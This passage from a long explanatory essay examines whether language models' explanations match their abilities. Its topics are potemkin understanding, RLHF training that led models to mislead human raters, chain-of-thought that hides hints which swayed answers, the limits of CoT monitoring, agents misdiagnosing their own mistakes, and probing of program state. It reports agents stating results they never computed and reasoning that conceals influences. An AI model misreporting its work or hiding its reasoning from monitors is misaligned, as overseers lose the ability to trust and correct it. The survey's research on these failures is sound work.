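| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Common words with new meanings caused more errors than invented words did, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main problem. Presumably, the model kept using the meanings it had already learned.

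Wu and Xiao then gave DeepSeek V4 Flash explanations of the terms. With the original definitions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. With explanations the model wrote from its own general knowledge, accuracy was 71%, because they corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of its errors, and for common words with new meanings, it was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

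Many infrastructure terms can be misleading as names for particular services. Engineers can usually clear a cache safely because it holds only copies of data stored elsewhere. But a company may have a service called "cache" that holds the only record of what customers have put in their baskets. An agent that knows what caches are could write an excellent explanation of why clearing this one is harmless, but it would be wrong because clearing it would erase that record.

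A coding agent can search for the local meaning, which the models in this study couldn't do, but finding it may not be enough. On real contracts, giving GPT-5.6 Terra the definition corrected only about half of its errors and made 83 right answers wrong. Models had drafted most of the questions, and some were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 27, mostly doubtful ones, and found 14 that were invalid or poorly supported by the source.

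### Why a good definition is convincing

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can show whether a person understands something, even though it covers only a few of the possible questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly can therefore be fairly sure that the student will get the haikus right too.

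They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f agrees with f\* on every question in S, then f = f\*

This guarantee covers only interpretations that people can have. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, answer every question in S correctly, and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. It would be enough, though, for every interpretation a model can have to be one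 that a person could also have.

Job interviews depend on the same assumption. An engineer who can clearly explain why a connection pool has run out can usually work out what a bigger pool would do. Agent A gave the explanation but couldn't work out the effect of enlarging the pool.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests why a language model may explain something well but do badly at related tasks. We expect these abilities to go together because we imagine a single understanding behind them. The paper compares a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each panel leaving notes for the next, so that no single understanding of the case produces the verdict. If separate mechanisms inside a model produce its explanations and its predictions, one can be good and the other bad.

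### Measuring the gap

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The model had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

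The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. A model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so for classification they doubled the share:

potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 1 then means that the model did no better than guessing, and 0 means that it made no mistakes.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
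|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall figure of 0.55 for classification is doubled, so about 27% of those answers were wrong, compared with 40% for generation, where the figure of 0.40 isn't doubled.

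In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in this scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, then seemed to recognise that they didn't. The SREGym agent was similarly inconsistent when it suspected the password but still blamed memory.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models grade their own answers. Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, in which the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. It correctly answered that the two are third cousins, since the children of brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. But when Claude was asked to grade this answer, it disagreed. The researchers count such a disagreement as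 a misunderstanding whether the answer or the grade is wrong, because a model that understood the concept would have got both right.

### Would people do better?

A tired person could also lose count of cousins. The formal definition counts such slips as errors, and a single wrong answer anywhere shows that f isn't f\*, so few people would count as understanding anything.

Some of the tasks were also much harder than giving a definition. For psychology, a model had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third. For literature, it might have to illustrate a technique while including dialogue, a set theme and a particular word. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and they give examples, but they report no scores for people on the same tasks. Their argument needs those scores, because if many economics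 students could define an equilibrium correctly but couldn't construct a game with the required one, a definition wouldn't be a keystone for people either.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, supports the view that application is simply harder. It keeps the required knowledge the same across levels and makes the application more demanding. None of eight models did better at the highest level than at the middle one. When the prompt supplied the knowledge, accuracy at the highest level was still 63% to 94%, and also stating how to apply it raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points. So a model can fail to apply knowledge it has even if it doesn't misunderstand that knowledge in some strange way.

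Training text may make this worse for some tasks. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested models on new Chinese words and found that they could often describe a word but not restore the form it came from. The paper attributes this to training data that doesn't link the words to their original forms, and to models not being trained to restore them. Similarly, definitions of a haiku are easy to find in training text, but no text contains the syllable count of a poem someone wrote this morning.

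An engineer can't infer from an agent's good explanation that it will correctly predict the effects of a change. This is true whether or not the gap between explaining and applying is peculiar to machines, so that question matters less to her.

### Newer models

The seven models are old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the define-then-use test on models from 2026. Results from related tests are mixed.

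The best result is from Wu and Xiao, who also gave models 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra used the stated meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. The leading models can therefore apply a simple definition when the question provides it, which is evidence against the claim that language models only recite.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging whether answers are valid with listing valid answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging, but on the simplest problems they scored 0.26 and 0.08 lower at listing. When the models could reason before answering, the gap on these problems disappeared for GPT-5.1 and almost disappeared for Opus 4.8. Without that reasoning, both models also had a large gap on code.

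Smaller models still have large gaps between what they can explain and what they can apply. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what characters in a story know with questions that require using this information, such as to predict what the characters will do. On one benchmark, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the second kind. Better prompting recovered part of the loss, so the models had some ability they hadn't used.

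*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) returned to the self-checking test from the 2025 study. It asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Agreement averaged 0.89 for valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for invalid ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average of the two, 0.78, matches the 2025 result, which that study reported as an incoherence of 0.22. The exact match is a coincidence, because the concepts and most of the models differ, but it's hard to see much progress between the two studies.

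The more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' medical knowledge. This is a correlation across only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes. Still, a model that applies the same wrong idea twice will agree with itself, so an agent's approval of its own diagnosis is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

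The test most like a coding agent's work is *PRBench* (2026), in which agents try to reproduce the results of physics papers. The agents often understood the method well and wrote complete code, but the code didn't produce the right numbers. They sometimes reported plausible results they had never computed.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because they discovered, when they tried to explain the mechanisms, that they didn't know them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was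 stronger for devices than for facts or the plots of films.

Like these participants, language models have unreliable confidence. But almost everyone can use a zip and has trouble only when explaining it, whereas a language model explains a concept easily and has trouble applying it. The objection to Mancoridis and colleagues requires that people often fail to apply what they can explain, and the study doesn't show this.

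Asking for an explanation tests understanding better in people than in language models. A colleague who doesn't know how the payment service gets its connections will probably get stuck halfway through explaining it, and both she and her listener will notice. A model seldom gets stuck, because it can fill the missing step with whatever usually comes next.

### Rewards for convincing answers

After the first stage of training, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model rates highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, both get the same reward, even though the one that only looks correct is often easier to produce.

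Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training the models with RLHF led people to approve more of their output, but the output was hardly more often correct, and people accepted many more of the wrong answers.

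| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the reviewers thought of writing.

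*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a time the standard evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward model never received the story, so its scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

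They repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. They didn't repeat the human judging or the other two settings. Their results also don't show that the missing text was the whole cause. When they used the newer model with the incomplete stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

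The numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence about normal RLHF. Chandna and colleagues still think the general risk is real, and they note that it has occurred in products trained on users' ratings. Someone who approves an incident report in three minutes, without opening the telemetry, is in much the same position as the reward model in the faulty set-up, which wasn't given the story. If developers trained a coding agent on such approvals, they would be rewarding reports for sounding right.

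Rewarding correctness instead seems to help. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. For programs, developers can base this reward on thorough tests. But rewarding an agent for getting a system working again would also reinforce wrong diagnoses, since some of the successful repairs in SREGym followed one.

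## Does the explanation report how the answer was reached?

An engineer who doubts an agent's diagnosis may ask how the agent reached it. The reply is more generated text, so it can sound as convincing as the diagnosis and still be wrong.

### Before the answer, after it, or after a mistake

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They then generate the answer from both the prompt and that reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer.

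A justification written after the answer can't have influenced that answer, but it may still influence what the agent does next, such as which repair it tries.

An engineer may also ask an agent to explain a past mistake, such as deleting the wrong files. The agent may write this explanation hours later, from whatever record of the session is still in its prompt, and in reply to a question that implies it did something wrong.

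### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's justification and the process behind it comes from simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable network that approximates the original and splits its activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9. They followed which features activated which others, and in many cases they checked these links by suppressing features in the original model.

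When the model added 36 and 59, two routes ran side by side:

- **Rough size:** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had looked it up in a memorised table.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

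Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the trace of this conversation showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to the network that made its answers more accurate, so its explanation need not match its method.

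The model's explanation is still a valid argument that the sum is 95, and anyone can check it. A justification for a diagnosis can be useful in the same way. If an agent cites a log line, the engineer can look at the line, even if the agent settled on the diagnosis before reading it.

The case concerns one model from 2024. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that those models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. So language models don't all add by the two routes found in Haiku.

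The mismatch doesn't show that the model can't add, and people may misreport their arithmetic too. In *Give or Take*, a study of mental arithmetic, participants said they had recalled the answer to about 63% of additions and counted for 24%. Most psychologists have long assumed that adults recall the answers to small sums. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that adults may instead count so quickly that the process is automatic. If they are right, many people who report recalling the answer to a small sum are mistaken about what they did.

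### Working backwards from a suggestion

Reasoning written before the answer can also misreport how the answer was reached. In another test, Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated that value, but the trace showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently led to the new one. When the problem needed only the square root of 64, which Haiku could work out, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

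The engineer who wrote "probably the pool again" had also suggested an answer, and an agent is presumably most likely to work backwards from that answer when the real cause is hard to find.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The study gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. If a model switched to that option, the study checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

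Young ran a similar test on twelve openly available models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
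| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely had any effect. The two hints that models acknowledged least often also most resemble what an agent sees at work. An agent asked to re-examine an incident can usually see its own earlier diagnosis, and often the opinion of someone who seems to know the system.

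The exact rates are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found, but Young's hints were more explicit and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. When Young applied a second method of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Whether the engineer sees what influenced an answer also depends on which part of the output they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of twelve open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answer would have missed the influence in about two thirds of the cases. This isn't surprising, since the answer to a multiple-choice question can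 be very short, but an agent's closing message also includes only part of a much longer record.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that no short text can list everything that contributed to a model's answer, so an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. This is a fair objection to calling the explanation "unfaithful", but the hint in these tests changed the answer, so a reader would want to know about it before almost anything else.

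Multiple-choice questions create a second problem, because a model can choose the hinted option by chance. Even a high score shows only that the model disclosed one planted influence, and it may have omitted others.

A hint can affect reasoning without making any single statement false. A model chooses which consideration to raise at each step, and *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can slightly bias each choice while every step still sounds plausible. A debugging agent influenced by the hint "probably the pool again" might accurately report the pool's log messages, size and waiting times. Checking each statement would not reveal the bias, because it would be in what the agent never looked up, such as the database's disk activity.

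### Calculations the model has to write down

Models could easily use the hints described so far without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they consistently failed without help, together with a hint to the answer. Some hints required calculation, such as working out the length of a phrase and adding 4,002. If a model gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the hint.

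METR scored the reasoning by two standards. The strict one required the reasoning to state that the model had used the clue. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7 to get 23. This misreports where the numbers came from but shows the calculation, so it passes only the relaxed standard.

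METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard, but models were still unreliable by the strict one. METR had to prompt the models unnaturally to make them use the clues consistently, which may have made them more open about using them.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar contrast in eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Dhoot used questions that each model could usually answer and added a hint pointing to a wrong option. A simple hint stated the option. A complex one might say that the answer's position was the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, counting A as 0. (The remainder is 2, so the answer is C.)

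With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most about 5 points, and models that followed the hint usually wrote out the calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic show only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may sometimes have mentioned the hint in reasoning that the summary left out.

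Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing out the steps, but most of the other models couldn't. A calculation that today's agent has to write out may therefore not appear in a later agent's written reasoning. In Dhoot's tests, though, models usually wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to.

### A patient's sex and a thyroid diagnosis

An engineer cannot always trust reasoning, even on problems too hard to solve without it, though these results suggest otherwise. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. Their main result uses only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning.

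They deleted one detail from a description, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model was right with and without it. From this they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced:

minimum share = (accuracy with the detail − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the detail

If accuracy were 50% with the patient's sex and 40% without it, the minimum would be (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%. The actual averages were 19% for sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model often repeated such details at the start of its reasoning but almost never gave either as a reason for its diagnosis.

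To test whether the model used details such as the patient's sex only when choosing its answer, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning it had written without a detail, added the detail to the description, and left the reasoning unchanged. Adding the patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and adding the thyroxine entry about 14%. So the details seem to have affected the answer mostly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, as the nudging account would predict, even though the model didn't name them as reasons.

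The method assumes that the reasoning should mention any detail with a sizeable effect, which people could dispute. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the result may not hold for the models in leading coding agents.

The findings are compatible with METR's. A model usually has to write out a hard calculation to get the result, but a detail can make one diagnosis seem more likely without a separate calculation. An engineer can therefore expect agent B's reasoning to include the arithmetic about the connection pool, but it may not show why the agent suspected the database first.

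### Unfaithful but right, faithful but wrong

An agent may recognise a familiar failure from the first error message and name the correct cause, then write a justification that implies it compared the disk readings first. The justification is unfaithful because the agent didn't reach its diagnosis that way. An engineer who notices the discrepancy should check the disk readings herself before rejecting the diagnosis.

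Conversely, an agent can report a bad inference accurately. The SREGym agent that blamed a nonexistent network rule may well have described exactly how it reached that conclusion. A faithful account is still useful because it helps locate the error. In this case, the agent inferred the rule from a delay and never checked whether the rule existed.

Another model session can help find bad inferences, but it also raises false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models, in separate sessions, to look for illogical steps in reasoning they had written earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions in which human reviewers had confirmed such a step, but also 40 of the other 56. DeepSeek-R1 flagged both of its confirmed cases and only 34 of the other 170, but two cases are too few to say how reliable it is.

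### Asking an agent why it went wrong

When an engineer asks an agent to explain its mistake, the model has no log of why it preferred one command to another. The agent may also take her question as a hint. If she asks "Why didn't you check the cache?", it may well apologise for not checking, even if checking would have made no difference. Claude gave this kind of explanation during the faulty release, when it said that its prose had left out the important details.

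Researchers seem to have published little on whether such apologies are accurate, but related work shows that the decisive mistake is hard to find even with the whole trajectory available. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool for finding it. The tool found only 19% to 26% of decisive mistakes made in the first fifth of a coding agent's steps, depending on the model it used, and 54% to 57% of those made around the middle. An early mistake is harder to spot because everything after it follows from the same false assumption, so the record contains no visible change from good work to bad. The tool sometimes chose the step where the damage became obvious, much as diagnostic agents mistake a symptom for the cause.

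An apology could easily go wrong in the same way. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes coding agents that settled on a wrong diagnosis and then tried one plausible repair after another. Such an agent could apologise for the failed repairs without mentioning the diagnosis, which was its main mistake.

*My FAULT* (2026) has an agent diagnose its own errors during training and uses the diagnosis to assign penalties to individual steps. In one simulated household task, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it on a table. It tried three times to heat the tomato and failed, later assumed that the tomato was hot, examined it, found it cold, and corrected itself. About 89% of the penalty fell on the three failed attempts, which is reasonable, but about 10% fell on the examination that exposed the error. This is a single example, but an engineer who acted on a similar misjudgement might tell her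 agent to skip a check that catches its errors.

She should therefore treat an apology as a hypothesis and check it against the trajectory. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has labels suited to this. When an agent dismisses a failing test as unrelated to its work, the label records whether the claim is supported by a test of the original code, unverified, or contradicted by the trajectory.

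Suppose an agent was supposed to change a test copy of a database but changed the live one. It explains that it assumed it was connected to the copy and never checked. An engineer searches the trajectory for any command that displayed the database's address. If the agent displayed the live address shortly before making the change, the trajectory contradicts its claim that it never checked. Telling the agent to check the address next time might then achieve little, and the engineer would do better to remove its permission to change the live database.

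If the agent never displayed the address, the trajectory supports "never checked" but can't confirm "assumed". *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a similar limit. Its comparisons of trajectories show where failed and successful runs diverge, but not exactly why a particular run failed. To test the assumption, she could restart the session several times from just before the change, in a harmless copy of the system, with the address stated plainly in the prompt. If the agent still changes the stand-in for the live database, a mistaken belief about the address doesn't explain the error.

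## Do language models represent the state of the programs they handle?

An agent's account of what it believed about a database may be wrong, so researchers need other evidence of what a model represents. They can look inside the neural network for a representation of a fact about a program, or ask the model to predict what the program will do and then run the program to check. Most of these studies use short programs, which are far simpler than infrastructure but let researchers establish the correct answers exactly.

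A program's state is what it has stored at a given moment, such as the values of its variables. *CWM* (2025), a report from Meta on a language model for code, contains this small example:

- Set y to a.
- For each i from 0 to b − 1, add y × i to y.
- Return y.

If a is 1 and b is 3, y is 1 after the first round, 2 after the second and 6 after the third. The number 6 appears nowhere in the function or its inputs. A model that answers 6 may have tracked y through the rounds, or it may have guessed from similar code in its training text.

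### Probes and interventions

When a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to guess a fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

P(fact is true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h's are the activations, the w's and b are values the probe learns, and σ converts the total into a probability.

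If a probe does much better than chance on new programs, the activations contain information about the fact, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic can estimate a car's speed from engine noise, even though the noise doesn't move the car. A powerful probe might also compute the fact from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they often retrain a probe on scrambled labels to check that it then fails.

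Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations to represent a different fact, then letting the model continue. If its output changes to fit the new fact, the model was probably using that information.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, described in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In the board game Othello, a player turns over the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They used a probe to read the contents of most squares from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, so the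 model can't have been relying on memorised games.

Their linear probes did badly, which left open how much of the board state the more powerful probes were computing themselves instead of reading from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe succeeds if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned similar features of the board.

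In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model only to predict the text of programs that steer a robot around a grid. Linear probes on the model's activations could still recover the robot's position and direction partway through a program. To check whether the probes were learning to run the programs themselves, Jin and Rinard redefined the commands and trained new probes to predict the robot's state under the new meanings. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the activations contained something specific to the original meanings.

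These results refute the claim that a network trained to predict text can learn only surface patterns. But Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, where a list of moves completely determines the board.

### Probing a coding agent at work

Models trained on ordinary code are harder to study because nobody controls what they learn. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a 2022 study found that code models represented a program's structure and names well but captured little about whether two programs compute the same thing.

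Silva and colleagues probed two openly available models while they worked as coding agents. The agents made 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks in real software projects. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the code could be parsed, whether it passed all the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that had passed now failed. They then trained linear probes to predict each result from the models' activations.

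The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the code passes its tests than to one when it doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For passing all the tests, the best probe reached 0.83 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 with Laguna-XS.2. Probes trained on scrambled labels scored 0.5. A probe trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, though less well.

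So the activations contain information about whether the agent's code works. If that is also true of commercial models, an agent that reports a broken change as finished may have had information that the change was broken. But the agents also ran tests and read the results, so the probe may partly detect that the model has just read an error message. Whether code passes its tests is also a much coarser fact than the value of a variable.

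Silva and colleagues' second, bolder claim is that the model represents edits it has not yet made. They call this a "programming horizon". On one benchmark, a probe could predict whether Laguna's code would pass its tests 25 steps later with an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.82 for the code as it stood. On the other benchmark, the AUC fell to about 0.55.

These results may have simpler explanations. Across all the attempts, agents took a median of 52 steps and made a median of two edits, so the code may often be unchanged 25 steps later. A probe could also learn to detect easy tasks, which would help it predict the outcome any number of steps ahead. This may be why the AUC on the first benchmark stopped falling and was still about 0.60 at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge that their probes can't show whether the agents use this information.

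### An answer the model contains but can't use

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish information that a probe can read from information that the model can use. They gave models short Python programs with single-digit answers and, at each layer, used a linear probe to try to read the answer. They also copied the activations at the end of the prompt into a second run of the same model, whose prompt contained the question but no code. If the remaining layers then produced the right digit, the answer was in a form the model could use.

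In the main model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could read the answer on average about 11 layers (38% of the network's depth) before the model could use it, in cases where both happened. Sometimes the answer never became usable. When the functions in a program called one another three levels deep instead of one, the share of programs for which the answer became usable and the model then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. Yet probes could first read the answer at about the same network depth for both kinds of program, so a researcher who relied on probes alone could have concluded that the model handled both equally well.

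Interventions confirmed that some of the information the models left unused could produce correct answers. In some programs, a probe could read the answer from the model's activations, but the model never got it into a usable form. Chen and colleagues copied the activations from the layer where the probe first succeeded to a point near the end of the network, which corrected 22% to 38% of these answers, depending on the type of program. In other cases, the answer became usable but later layers corrupted it. Restoring the earlier activations corrected 47.8% of those.

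A loop that repeats a calculation three times does the same work as three written-out copies of it, but the model failed to reach a usable answer more often for the copies. For 70 programs that the model got wrong in the written-out form, Chen and colleagues copied in part of the activity of two late layers from its run on the matching loop. This corrected 13 of the answers, while activity from an unrelated program corrected none. The model therefore had some of the mechanisms it needed, but the form of the code affected whether they produced the right answer.

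The models in this study answered immediately, without writing out any steps. A coding agent can write notes or run the program, so it may avoid many of these failures. The study is more useful as a warning about probes, because an agent's network could contain a fact that would disprove its diagnosis and the agent could still write that diagnosis.

### Predicting what code will do

Behavioural tests check only whether a model predicts correctly, so they avoid the question of what a probe means. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) describes CRUXEval as the first comprehensive test of this kind. In CRUXEval, a model is given a short Python function and must predict either its output for a given input or an input that would produce a given output. Later tests cover more than the result. *CoRE* (2026) includes questions about the values of variables partway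 through execution, about four per problem on average, because a model can reach the right output through incorrect reasoning. A diagnostic agent can also name the right component through incorrect reasoning.

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is an attempt to teach a model directly what happens when code runs, which ordinary training text seldom shows. Meta collected more than 120 million Python functions, ran them, and recorded the local variables before and after each line. It then used these records to train a 32-billion-parameter model to predict, from the code and the current variables, which line runs next and what the variables will be afterward.

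On CRUXEval, CWM predicted the output correctly in these shares of cases, depending on how it answered:

| How CWM answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gave the result at once, in the format of the training records | 58.1% |
| Gave the result at once, in the usual test format | 66.6% |
| Wrote out the variables after every line | 87.7% |
| Reasoned in ordinary language first | 94.3% |

Writing out the steps made a large difference, which fits METR's finding that models usually have to write down difficult calculations. In a similar run, about 97% of the individual states in CWM's line-by-line records matched the real ones exactly. The model can therefore write out a working simulation of a program this size, whatever its activations represent.

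But this ability did little to help the model fix bugs. Meta trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, adding one kind of training data at a time to measure the effect of each. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs from public software projects.

| Training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that developers proposed to public projects | 44.6% | 18.6% |
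| The same, plus execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus records of agents at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

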